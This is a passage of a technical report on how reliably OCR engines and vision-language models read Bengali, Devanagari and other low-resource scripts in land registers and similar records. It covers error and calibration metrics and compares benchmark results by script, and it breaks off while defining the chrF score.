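# How reliably AI models read documents in low-resource scripts when the decision is high-stakes

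## How models read documents, and how their reliability is measured

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into characters that a computer can store and search. Inventors were trying to do this by machine in the 1910s, and by the 1950s devices matched printed characters against stored templates. Today recognition is usually one step in a longer process. For example, an office scans a form, software turns the scan into a record, and a clerk or another program acts on the record. Some of these records determine people's rights, such as the handwritten land registers of Bangladesh or the voter roll of the Indian state of West Bengal.

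How far the record can be trusted depends on the script, the quality of the scan, the kind of software and what counts as correct. The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as faithful transcription, meaning that the output should contain everything visible on the page and nothing the image doesn't support. By that standard, a sensible guess at an illegible name is an error, even when the guess is a real name.

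### From scan to record

A page of a land register, for example, carries a record number, a list of plot numbers, and the owners' names and addresses. The office wants each of these as a separate field in a database.

The older way to extract a value such as a plot number from a document starts with an OCR engine, software that recognises printed or handwritten characters in an image. *MDPBench* (2026), a test of document reading in many languages, describes the usual sequence. One model finds the blocks on the page, others locate and recognise the text inside them, and the software merges the pieces and reconstructs the reading order. The output is text with positions. Another program, either a set of rules or a text-only language model, then has to decide which string is the plot number.

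Each of these stages can introduce errors. A blurred or badly cropped scan loses detail that no later stage can restore. If the layout model misses a column, the recogniser never receives it. The recogniser may swap one digit for another, and a wrong reading order may attach a father's name to the wrong owner. *Qianfan-OCR* (2026) points out that once the engine has extracted the text, the next stage no longer has the page's visual appearance to work from. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this loss by passing the output of EasyOCR, a general-purpose engine, to a language model. On register index pages, the correct record number appeared somewhere in the engine's output at most 49% of the time. When it did appear, the language model picked it out of about thirty digit strings in only 32% of cases, because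 it had no access to the layout. An engine trained on handwritten Bengali would probably have captured the correct number more often without making it easier for the language model to pick out.

The newer method uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and an instruction and generates text. An encoder converts the image into a series of numerical vectors, a second component converts those into a form the language model can use, and the language model generates its answer one token (a character or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image and the tokens before it. If instructed to produce a record with named fields, the VLM fills them in directly, so layout, recognition and extraction happen together.

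Using a single vision-language model (VLM) to read a page removes the handoffs between separate steps and some of the errors they cause, but it introduces other errors. A language model is trained to predict which text usually follows which. Li and colleagues warn that where the image is faint or the layout unfamiliar, the model may produce likely text that is not on the page, or skip the difficult part. They report two cases that show how this can go unnoticed. A faulty data loader kept blank pages out of the training of olmOCR 2, a document VLM, and the model then invented text when given a blank page. Its benchmark scores were the same before and after the fault was repaired. In the other case, a document reader called MonkeyOCRv2 got 55.4% right on scrambled text, where neighbouring words give no help. A change in training that made it rely more on the pixels raised this to 72.1%. Plot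 numbers are a bit like scrambled text, since the neighbouring digits 3 and 1 don't make a 9 more likely than a 1.

Many current systems combine the two designs by using a layout model to cut the page into regions and a VLM to read each one. This keeps the outputs short, but any region the layout model misses is still lost.

People can step in at several points. Someone can reject a bad scan before any software reads it. Once the software has produced a draft record, simple rules can flag problems such as a repeated plot number, and a reviewer can compare the fields with the scan before a second person approves the record. This comparison is easier with an OCR engine, which returns coordinates that let the screen highlight where each value came from. Plain text from a VLM generally has no coordinates, so the reviewer has to search the scan for each value.

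### Why Indic scripts are hard to read

The main scripts of India and Bangladesh descend from Brahmi. Unlike in an alphabet, a letter in these scripts normally stands for a consonant plus a built-in vowel, often a short *a*, and extra signs change or cancel that vowel. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding the world's writing, treats the syllable as the working unit of these scripts. Letters change shape and position within a syllable.

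In Indic scripts, consonants with no vowel between them often fuse into one shape. In Bengali, ক (*k*) followed by ষ (*sh*) becomes ক্ষ, and a newcomer would recognise neither letter in it. A good font for one of these scripts may hold hundreds of such shapes, and a model needs examples of the rare ones too.

Vowel signs can sit above, below, before, after or around the consonant. Bengali কো (*ko*) has a single vowel sign with one half on each side of ক. In ব্যক্তি ("person"), the sign for the final *i* sits to the left of the joined consonants ক্ত, although readers pronounce it and computers store it after them. Copying the shapes from left to right would therefore give the wrong text.

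In Bengali script, small marks can change a consonant or the sound of a vowel. A dot under ড makes it ড়, a different consonant, and in চাঁদ ("moon") the crescent and dot above the first letter make the vowel nasal. Dust on the scanner can add a dot, and heavy image compression can remove one.

*Synthetic data generation for Indic handwritten text recognition* (2018) found that its system confused the Bengali digits ১ with ৯ (1 and 9) and ৩ with ৬ (3 and 6), and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, ४ with ५ (4 and 5). That was an early system, but Munim and colleagues later found that misread digits were still the most common error in every model they tested. Digits can also be confused across scripts, since the Bengali 4 (৪) looks like a Latin 8.

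The last difficulty is that the same visible character can be encoded in more than one way. Unicode gives each letter and sign its own number, called a code point, and one visible character may need several. The Hindi word किताब ("book") has three visible characters, कि, ता and ब, but five code points. *Bangla (Bengali) Orthography Notes* (Ishida, 2025) shows that the vowel sign in কো can be stored as one code point or two, with no difference in print. A program that compares raw code points would report an error where there is none, so the model's output and the correct text need converting to one standard form before scoring.

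OCR engines and VLMs have trouble with different items on this list. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Singh, 2026) sorts the errors that several systems made on 100 cleanly rendered Hindi sentences. EasyOCR made 69 errors in numerals and 3 in joined consonants. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open VLM, made 3 in numerals and 37 in joined consonants. Some of EasyOCR's numeral errors were harmless because it wrote the right number in Latin digits. Still, an office that tests a system on names learns little about how it handles plot numbers.

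### What makes a script low-resource

A low-resource script is a writing system with little digital text and few labelled page images for training models, however many people use it. The idea comes from research on languages. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020) classified the world's languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had, without considering the number of speakers. Researchers have no agreed cut-off for "low-resource". *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed how researchers use the term and found it applied both to languages with few native speakers and to languages with very many.

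A language can have many speakers but little data. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that Hindi has 350 million native speakers but accounts for only 0.04% of websites, while Burmese has 33 million speakers and accounts for 0.0025%. *grapheme-kit* (Nisfer, Kavindya and colleagues, 2026) describes Tamil as low-resource too, though it has more than 78 million speakers.

*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) sorts scripts into three tiers by their presence on the web. Latin is alone in the top tier, nine scripts including Arabic, Cyrillic, Chinese characters and Devanagari are in the middle, and the other 148 are at the bottom. The bottom tier includes scripts that nobody has written for centuries, but also Bengali, which more than 180 million people use and which is, by Ishida's account, the fifth most used writing system in the world. The low-resource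 label also depends on whether one is classifying a language or a script. *Cultural Fidelity* classes Hindi as low-resource, but Devanagari, the script it shares with Marathi and Nepali, is in the middle tier.

Training a reading model requires fonts as well as web text, because developers make much of the training material by rendering text as images. Kargaran and colleagues counted 1,907 font families for Latin in the Google Fonts collection, but the median for scripts in the bottom tier was one. A model trained on a single typeface is poorly prepared for a second one, let alone for handwriting. A script can also have a fair amount of digital text but almost no transcribed handwriting, a shortage that matters most to an office with a century of handwritten registers.

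### Counting errors

The standard measure is the character error rate (CER). Count the smallest number of character edits that turn the output into the true text, and divide by the length of the true text:

$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S* is the number of substitutions, *D* deletions, *I* insertions and *N* the number of characters in the true text. Because insertions count, a model that runs on and on can score above 100%, and some researchers cap the figure there. Word error rate is the same calculation with words in place of characters, so one wrong vowel sign makes the whole word wrong. Exact match is the share of fields, or of pages, that are right in every character.

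Suppose the register page has 600 characters in 100 words, and the software reads plot ৩১৯ (319) as ৩১১ (311). The page's CER is 1/600, or 0.17%, and its word error rate is 1%. Both rates look excellent, but the plot field is wrong, so the page fails exact match and the land is attached to someone else's record. Suppose a second system reads every field on the same page correctly but replaces twelve Bengali full stops (।) in the printed notes with Latin ones. Its CER is 2%, twelve times higher, but its errors harm no one. An office that chose between the two systems by CER would pick the first, even though its error is the harmful one.

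The longer a piece of text is, the less likely a system is to read all of it correctly. If a system reads each character correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of reading a 20-character name without error. For a typical entry of owners' names and addresses, which has 150 characters, the chance is 22%.

Independence is a poor assumption, though. In the owner entries that Munim and colleagues tested, the CER was about 4%. If errors were independent, well under 1% of entries would have been free of mistakes, but 31% were. Errors cluster on difficult pages and the text elsewhere is clean, which helps anyone who hopes to send only the difficult pages to a person. Clustering also means that exact match has to be measured directly, because it can't be calculated from CER.

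The error rate also depends on what counts as a character. If a system reads किताब as कताब, it has missed one of five code points (20%) but got one of three visible characters wrong (33%). If it drops the whole of कि, it has missed two of five code points (40%) but still only one of three visible characters. Singh says that counting code points understates errors in the structure of Devanagari, while Nisfer and colleagues say it penalizes them too heavily, and both can be right. Nisfer and colleagues confirmed this by deleting parts of sentences. Counting visible characters gave a higher error rate than counting code points when they deleted single code points, and a lower one when they deleted whole characters.

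Counting errors by code point or by visible character can change how accurate an OCR engine appears. In one test of the open-source engine Tesseract on rendered sentences, the character error rate (CER) for Tamil was 5.48% by code point and 0.62% by visible character. For Bengali the rates were 6.36% and 4.59%, and for Hindi they were nearly identical. The Tamil drop is suspiciously large, because it would take about fourteen code-point edits for every wrong character, more than a Tamil character contains. Much of it probably comes from the test software first merging equivalent encodings, such as the two ways of storing কো. A CER for an Indic script therefore means little without knowing which unit was counted and how the text was cleaned up first.

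### Scoring confidence

Error rates describe a batch of pages. To decide what to do with a single page, an office needs a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the model's output is to be right. Some systems calculate this score from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, and others ask the model to state a number.

A score is calibrated if it agrees with accuracy, so that of all the outputs scored 0.9, about 90% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the outputs into *M* bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

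$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of outputs and |*B*ₘ| the number in bin *m*. Ten bins are common, and *VL-Calibration* (2026) uses ten for VLMs. An invented example with 1,000 fields, all of which happen to fall into three of the ten bins, shows the arithmetic:

| Confidence bin | Fields | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of fields |
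|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.061. The system's confidence scores are too high in every bin, and they are most inflated where the system is least accurate.

Ranking has a separate standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If every field in a row of the table had that row's average confidence score, and ties counted as half, the AUROC would be 0.80.

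Scores can be well calibrated but poor at ranking fields, or the reverse. If all 1,000 fields get the same score, 0.823, which is the share of them that are right, calibration is perfect (an ECE of 0) but the score is useless for picking out errors (an AUROC of 0.5). If each of the original scores is instead divided by ten, the AUROC stays at 0.80 because the order hasn't changed, but the ECE rises to about 0.73. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an extreme example in which no score exceeds 0.001 and the AUROC is still perfect.

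A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested a small vision-language model on identifying food in clean and degraded photographs, and compared two confidence scores for the same answers. The confidence the model stated had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 of the score computed from its token probabilities. But the stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56, barely above chance, while the token-probability score had 0.95. A model can get a low ECE this way if it gives a confidence of roughly 0.9 every time and is right roughly 90% of the time. The test used food photographs with four answer options each, so these figures will not carry over to handwritten registers, but a low ECE can hide the same problem there.

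Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how the score is used. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, found that the method that ranked answers best was among the worst calibrated on several models. It recommends choosing a method for its ranking when the score decides which cases the model should decline, and for its calibration when a clinician will see the score. Calibration is also easier to fix than ranking. Given enough checked pages, an office can rescale a well-ranked score until it is calibrated without changing the order, but rescaling can't produce a ranking from a score that is the same for every page.

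The score earns its keep when the office sets a threshold. Deferral means sending a case to a person because its score falls below the threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that pass, and selective accuracy is the accuracy among those. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, write these as probabilities. For a case *x* with confidence *ĉ(x)*, predicted value *ŷ(x)*, true value *y* and threshold *τ*:

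$$\text{coverage} = P\bigl(\hat c(x) \ge \tau\bigr), \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = P\bigl(\hat y(x) = y \mid \hat c(x) \ge \tau\bigr)$$

At a threshold of 0.9, coverage for the fields in the table is 70% and selective accuracy is 94%. People check the other 300 fields, which contain 135 of the 177 errors. The remaining 42 errors have high scores, so no one checks them. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would leave only 100 fields to check, but 112 errors would get through.

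Measured accuracy also depends on whether the office counts fields or pages. If a page has five fields, each read correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole page is correct only about 90% of the time. A selective accuracy that seems high enough for one field may therefore be too low for a complete land record.

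## Measuring errors on printed text, script by script

Clean print is the place to start measuring because it is the easiest material an office can give a model. If a model can't read a script in print, no confidence threshold will make it useful for handwriting in that script. Published scores now exist for most of the world's scripts, but some are hard to reconcile. For Manipuri, the official language of the Indian state of Manipur, a Google model read 89% of words correctly in one 2026 test, while a later version read fewer than 1% in another.

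### One test for 158 scripts

GlotOCR Bench, which Kargaran and colleagues released in April 2026, is the broadest of these tests, covering 158 of the 172 scripts in Unicode. For each script, the researchers collected real text, mostly sentences of 30 to 100 characters, and rendered it as images in randomly chosen fonts that could display it. Most scripts have 100 sentences, but Latin has 4,000, and 68 scripts have fewer than 100 because little digital text exists in them.

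Every sentence comes in two versions, clean and degraded. The clean version is text on a plain white background, tilted by at most one degree. To make the degraded version, software puts the text on a scanned paper texture, warps it, fades the ink, removes small pieces of the ink, lowers the resolution and compresses the file.

The main score is the share of sentences with a character error rate (CER) of 5% or less. That allows one wrong character in a 30-character sentence and five in a 100-character sentence. The scoring is also lenient because it ignores spaces and keeps the best result from four versions of each output, including one in reverse order and one without combining marks.

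The test covered fourteen models, twelve open and two closed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best on clean images, with 95.3% for Latin, 82.7% for the nine scripts in the middle tier and 7.7% for the other 148. Two versions of dots.ocr, an open document reader, tied with it on those 148. The averages over all fourteen models were 87.6%, 60.0% and 2.3%. If only perfect sentences count, Gemini scored 66.1% for the middle tier and 86.0% for Latin, so even on clean images in the best-supported script, about one sentence in seven contained a mistake.

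Almost no script in the tier has a pass rate near the 7.7% average. In twelve of the 148 scripts, including Tamil, Gujarati, Armenian and Georgian, between 63% and 99% of Gemini's sentences passed. In six more, between 1% and 32% did, and in the remaining 130, none passed. Many of those 130 are ancient scripts that no land office needs, such as Phoenician and Linear B, but they also include N'Ko and Vai, which people in West Africa write today, and Kaithi and Modi, which clerks in northern and western India once used for official records. An office should therefore look up the result for its own script and ignore the tier average.

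The table shows the percentage of sentences with a CER of 5% or less on clean images in selected scripts. The scores are from April 2026. Ol Chiki is the script of Santali, a language of eastern India, and Meetei Mayek is one of the two scripts of Manipuri. Qwen3-VL-8B is a small open VLM, and GPT-4.1 is a model from OpenAI.

| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
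| Latin | 95.3 | 91.8 | 83.2 | 89.5 |
| Devanagari | 93.5 | 90.2 | 65.8 | 70.8 |
| Tamil | 99 | 88 | 73 | 7 |
| Bengali | 63 | 73 | 27 | 33 |
| Odia | 82 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sinhala | 74 | 89 | 1 | 0 |
| Khmer | 28 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethiopic | 19 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Meetei Mayek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ol Chiki | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No model is the best choice for every script. The open model dots.ocr beat Gemini by 46 points on Ethiopic but failed completely on Odia. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, also open, passed on 98% of Tamil sentences but only 1% of Devanagari ones, although Devanagari has far more text on the web. The amount of web text in each script helps explain the overall pattern, but the developer's choice of training data seems to determine how well a particular model reads a particular script.

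Small differences in the table mean little. With 100 sentences, a score of 63% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the test can't show whether Gemini or dots.ocr reads Bengali better. The scores of zero are more certain, because a model that fails all 100 sentences is very unlikely to have a true success rate above 3% on sentences like these.

Kargaran and colleagues also ran six of the stronger models on images degraded to look old, and all of them got worse in every tier. On Latin, GPT-4.1 lost 13.8% of its score, falling from 83.2% to roughly 72%. olmOCR-2, an open document reader, lost 19.7%, falling from 90.5% to roughly 73%, which erased nearly all of its lead over GPT-4.1. The middle tier lost more points than Latin did, while scores in the bottom tier were already too low to fall much further. Even the degraded images are synthetic, and a real Devanagari page can have stamps,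 stains and worn type that the software doesn't imitate.

The results for the closed models don't show what the strongest models could do in April 2026, let alone what they can do now. Flash-Lite is the light, cheap member of its family, and GPT-4.1 was a year old when the benchmark came out.

### Output in the wrong script

A model that can't read a script rarely leaves the answer blank. Averaged over the fourteen models and all the scripts, 68.4% of outputs were in the wrong script, 12.5% were in the correct one, and 6.0% were empty. The other 13.1% were meaningless text, such as repeated digits or runs of punctuation.

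When models produced the wrong script, it was mostly one with plenty of training data, usually Latin, Arabic or Devanagari, and often one related to the script on the page. Some turned Gujarati into Devanagari, and some turned Thaana, the script of the Maldives, into Arabic. The exception was dots.ocr, which returned nothing 42.1% of the time. For an office, an empty result is much better than text in the wrong script, because software can send empty results to a person without a confidence score.

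The 68.4% is an average that counts all 158 scripts equally, so it is dominated by the 103 for which no model produced a single answer in the right script. For Bengali, by contrast, twelve of the fourteen models answered at least 96% of the sentences in Bengali script.

Wrong-script output is also easy to catch, since a program can look up which script each character belongs to. An office should run that check, but it will miss the worse cases, where the script is right and the text is wrong. Gemini's output was in Meetei Mayek for 97% of the Meetei Mayek sentences, but none of them came within the 5% error threshold. GPT-4.1's output was in Odia script for every Odia sentence, and 4% met the threshold. Such a page looks fine to a clerk who doesn't read the script, and it can look fluent even to one who does.

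Telling the model what it's looking at doesn't help much either, so a better prompt won't solve the problem for a script the model has never learned. Kargaran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image, which is more information than any office could supply. Of 149 scripts, 125 showed no change, 21 improved and 3 got worse, for an average gain of 0.7 percentage points. Chinese characters improved by more than 20 points because the list stopped the model from replacing rare characters with common ones.

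### Whole pages from Indian books

Rendered sentences have no columns, footnotes or broken type. *IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 876 images of real pages in ten Indian languages, mostly from printed books. The pages came from Wikisource, an online library whose volunteers transcribe public-domain works and check each other's transcriptions. The results date from November 2025.

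The researchers divided the number of edits by the length of the longer text, so that no page could score worse than 100%. The cap mattered because LLaMA-4, an open model from Meta, sometimes repeated itself until it reached its output limit. Only about 7% of its outputs had an ordinary error rate over 100%, but some were so long that its average word error rate in Malayalam reached 2,500%. It ranked third overall by the capped measure. When models are compared by average CER, it helps to check whether a few very long outputs produced the result.

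Gemini 2.5 Flash had the fewest errors in all ten languages. Its character error rate was 1.8% for Marathi, 3.0% for Tamil, 4.0% for Bengali, 5.9% for Hindi, 18.6% for Odia and 30.6% for Malayalam. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 32.7% for Bengali and 78.5% for Malayalam.

Gemini made three times as many errors in Hindi as in Marathi. The two languages share a script, so the difference probably comes from the books. The Hindi pages, for example, were the longest in the set, averaging 329 words.

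Character and word error rates can rank languages differently. Tamil has a lower character error rate than Bengali (3.0% against 4.0%) but a higher word error rate (15.3% against 11.3%). Tamil words are long, so the same character error rate puts mistakes in a larger share of them. Word error rates therefore can't show which languages a model reads best, although they're fine for comparing models on one language.

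A few months later, the same company, Krutrim AI, tested its own OCR models on the same pages. In *Designing Production-Scale OCR for India* (February 2026), Faraz, Kolla and colleagues took a small open model that had not been trained to read most Indian scripts and trained it further on 1.1 million page images. The resulting model, Chitrapathak-2, cut character error from 78.8% to 5.7% on Tamil, from 93.1% to 4.8% on Kannada, and from 97.1% to 21.8% on Odia. On Telugu, its error was 6.7%, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

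So an open model's very poor score can be temporary. But the reference text for those 1.1 million images came from Google's commercial OCR service, which the researchers themselves call a noisy source. A model trained on an OCR engine's output is likely to learn some of that engine's mistakes, and nobody can use the method for a script that no engine reads yet.

Chitrapathak-2 was also trained and tested on printed books. Faraz and colleagues report that it does worse on rare scripts and on forms, and that index pages cause it to merge, skip or misorder lines. Land registers are more like forms and index pages than novels.

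### Why two tests disagree about Manipuri

Neither of the book-page studies covers India's smaller official languages. Two newer tests do, and both come from organisations whose own models are in the table.

*Sarvam Vision*, from the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI, describes a document-reading model with 3 billion parameters and the company's own test of 20,267 samples in 22 languages. The samples are blocks of text, such as paragraphs, cut from pages printed between 1800 and the present. Sarvam's model came first in every language except Odia, where Google's OCR service was slightly ahead. *India's Sarvam AI outperforms global peers in OCR, speech models*, published by the news agency IANS on 9 February 2026, reported the company's claim to have beaten Google and OpenAI.

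The second test came out in September 2026 with *IndicOCR* (Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat, 2026), an open reader for English and the same 22 languages. A small layout model finds the blocks on a page, and a VLM with 0.8 billion parameters reads them. Sankrityayan (2026), in *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech*, points out that the printed-text benchmark is internal and scores individual blocks, so it doesn't count mistakes in reading order.

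This second test gives a rough check on Sarvam's claim. Sarvam's model still has the highest overall score, with 86.6% of words correct, compared with IndicOCR's own 86.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.4%. Gemini trails overall only because of its results in Manipuri and Santali. Without those two languages, Gemini would average 88.0% and Sarvam 87.5%, and Gemini is ahead in 13 of the 22 Indian languages. The overall score is therefore not a useful guide for a buyer who needs Bengali or Hindi.

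The next table shows Gemini models' scores on all four tests. For each language, the first column gives the share of rendered sentences that passed in GlotOCR Bench for a script the language uses (Devanagari for Hindi, Meetei Mayek for Manipuri, Ol Chiki for Santali). The second is 100 minus the word error on Wikisource pages. The last two are word accuracy on Sarvam's blocks and on IndicOCR's.

| | Sentences, April 2026 | Whole pages, November 2025 | Blocks, February 2026 | Blocks, September 2026 |
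|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini version | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 Flash | 3 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
| Hindi | 93.5 | 84.0 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Tamil | 99 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| Bengali | 63 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 92.5 |
| Telugu | 92 | 66.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Odia | 82 | 58.3 | 75.4 | 84.8 |
| Malayalam | 81 | 40.4 | 87.1 | 90.6 |
| Manipuri | 0 | not tested | 89.3 | 0.8 |
| Santali | 0 | not tested | 64.0 | 0.2 |

The Manipuri row is the strangest, probably because people write the language in two scripts. *What Can Low Resource Languages Learn From Each Other?* (Achyuth P, Shah and Arora, 2026) lists it under both Bengali-Assamese and Meetei Mayek. Sarvam AI writes the language's name in Bengali letters in its list of supported languages, and a model that reads Bengali would already have most of what it needs to read Manipuri pages in that script.

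The September test almost certainly uses Meetei Mayek for Manipuri. Sankrityayan counts 13 scripts for IndicOCR's 23 languages. Latin, Arabic, Devanagari, Bengali, Gurmukhi, Gujarati, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam account for eleven, so the count reaches 13 only if Meetei Mayek and Ol Chiki are the other two. This is an inference, because neither organisation names the script of its Manipuri samples, but it also fits the zeros in GlotOCR Bench.

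The Santali results are harder to interpret. Santali appears in Ol Chiki in Sarvam's list, but models that score about zero on Ol Chiki elsewhere get between 27% and 64% of words right on Sarvam's Santali samples. Ol Chiki dates from the 1920s and Sarvam's pages go back to 1800, so the samples may well mix Ol Chiki with older books in other scripts.

The Malayalam row has a different cause. Surya, an open-source OCR engine, was run on both the Wikisource test and Sarvam's test, with results published in the same month. Malayalam was its best language on Sarvam's blocks, with 83.8% of words correct, but its worst on the Wikisource pages, with a word error of 73.5%. Since the same engine read Sarvam's Malayalam well, the Wikisource books must be unusually hard, or their reference transcriptions must follow different conventions from the models' output. Either way, a score of 40% for Malayalam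 mainly reflects those pages rather than how well the models read the language.

Results vary partly because some tests include more of the reading task than others. Achyuth P and colleagues used images of single words that had already been located and cropped. In August 2026 their model correctly read 98.7% of printed Bengali words and 95.1% of Odia ones, after training on only 10,000 real and 240,000 synthetic images per language. Blocks of text are harder than single words, and whole pages are harder still because the model has to find the columns and keep the lines in order. An office that scans pages should expect results closer to the whole-page figures.

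The 63% for Bengali is the share of sentences in which at most 5% of characters are wrong. If a model's average character error is around 4%, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's was on Bengali pages, many sentences will exceed that limit. So a third of sentences can fail even when more than 90% of words are right.

For Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, the tests agree better than they first appear to. By September 2026 a strong model got 92% to 96% of words right in blocks of ordinary print and did somewhat worse on old books and full pages. Accuracy for Odia and Telugu was around 85%. These rates are good enough for searching an archive but not for copying a name into a land title unchecked, since even at 96% one word in 25 is wrong.

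Gemini 3.1 Pro could not read Meetei Mayek or Ol Chiki, the scripts used for Manipuri and Santali in these tests. It is the newest closed model with a score for every language tested (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appears on the *IndicOCR* page, but only for English). IndicOCR, a far smaller model, got 83.8% of words right in Manipuri and 74.7% in Santali, because its developers set out to cover all 22 languages. A newer general model may well read both scripts, so an office that needs them should run the test again before ruling such a model out.

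### One language, three scripts

Comparing Bengali with Odia changes the script, the language and the books all at once. Kazakh offers a cleaner comparison, because its speakers use Cyrillic in Central Asia, an Arabic-based script in China and Iran, and Latin in Turkey and Europe. Gagnier, Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026), in *KazakhOCR*, rendered Kazakh text in all three, with random fonts, colours, blur and tilt, and gave 200 images per script to three small open VLMs and to Tesseract. These are their character and word error rates:

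| System | Cyrillic CER / WER | Latin CER / WER | Arabic CER / WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.3 / 13.4 | 26.4 / 57.4 | 35.5 / 90.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 18.2 / 49.8 | 21.6 / 66.3 | 37.3 / 90.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 / 42.9 | 31.0 / 79.2 | 72.5 / 103.0 |
| Tesseract | 4.3 / 30.3 | 11.4 / 51.6 | 15.0 / 47.5 |

Qwen made five times as many character errors in Kazakh written in Latin letters as in Cyrillic, even though Latin is the best-supported script in the world. The Latin text was transliterated from Cyrillic Wikipedia articles, so the kind of writing was the same. But Kazakh is rarely written in Latin letters, and the accented letters appear in combinations that few models have been trained on. A model that is accurate on a script in general can still make many errors when the language is rarely written in it.

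Every system had its highest character error rate in Arabic script, though Tesseract got slightly more words wrong in Latin script. When asked to name the language of the Arabic-script text, the VLMs answered Kazakh at most 1.1% of the time and usually said Arabic, Farsi or Kurdish. The Arabic-script text came from a different collection, so its results are less directly comparable with those for the other scripts.

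Gagnier and colleagues conclude that Tesseract beats the VLMs in all three scripts. That holds for character error rate, but Qwen has a far lower word error rate in Cyrillic, at 13.4% against Tesseract's 30.3%. Tesseract gets fewer characters wrong but spreads its errors over more words. Qwen's pattern is better for an office that needs whole names to be right, provided someone can find the words that are wrong. The models were small and the images synthetic, so the figures don't carry over to large systems, and the main result to take from the study is the gap between scripts.

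### Choosing a test set for one's own script

An office should first check which script its pages use and whether a published test used the same one. The language's name isn't enough to tell, because some languages, such as Manipuri, are written in more than one script. If the test's correct transcriptions are public, a few lines of code can count how many of their characters belong to each Unicode script.

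Public test sets are useful for ruling models out. Testing a model on a hundred GlotOCR Bench sentences takes minutes and shows whether it can read the script at all. Kargaran and colleagues also released the software that renders the images, so an office can make test images of local surnames and village names. *Towards Deployable OCR Models for Indic Languages* introduces Mozhi, a set of 1.2 million images of printed words in 13 languages, though its Manipuri is in Bengali letters. Sarkar, Mondal and colleagues cover nine rarer languages, including Santali in Ol Chiki, in *Printed OCR for Extremely Low-resource Indic Languages*. For Meetei Mayek, *A Benchmark Dataset for Printed Meitei/Meetei Script Character Recognition* (2022) provides 824 scanned pages with their text.

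A good result on a public test set is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the model may have been trained on the answers. Wikisource, for example, publishes its page images together with the transcriptions. Public labels can also be wrong. In the Gujarati part of one well-known set of photographed signs, Achyuth P and colleagues found Hindi samples, incorrect transcriptions and images with no visible text, which they had to remove before testing.

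An office should choose a system by testing the candidates on its own pages. It should draw these at random from the whole archive, because a clerk asked for "typical" pages will tend to pick legible ones. Two people who read the script should type each page independently, then settle their differences. Correcting a draft from one of the candidate systems is faster, but tired people miss plausible errors, which favours the system that produced the draft.

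The score should measure the task the model will be used for. Faraz and colleagues scored a second model this way, one that fills in fields from nine kinds of Indian government document in English. The best version got 89.8% of fields exactly right, against 86.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So even in English, on known types of document, about one field in ten was wrong. Turning crooked or sideways pages upright first raised an earlier version's score from 82.1% to 88.7%, so the test should use the same clean-up steps the office will use.

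The number of fields needed depends on how small an error rate the office wants to confirm. Measuring an error rate of about 5% to within two points either way takes roughly 460 fields. If 300 fields all come out right, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Both figures assume independent errors, but errors tend to cluster on bad pages, so 460 fields from 230 pages give a more reliable estimate than 460 fields from 20 pages. An archive in two scripts needs a full sample for each script.

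## Testing on real scans and handwriting

Many tests use sentences rendered in a font because these are easy to make and come with exact transcriptions. But every ক in a given font looks the same, so a system can do well on these images and still fail on the paper documents in an office's files.

### Ten systems on clean and real print

In mid-2026 Singh ran ten systems on 100 Hindi sentences rendered in five fonts, and then on 300 scans of real print in the same script. The main score was chrF++, which compares the output with the true text by the short runs of characters they share, and also by shared words and pairs of words. Let *P* be the share of the output's runs that also occur in the true text, and *R* the share of the true text's runs that also occur in the output, each averaged over the different run lengths. Then

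$$\mathrm{chrF} = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

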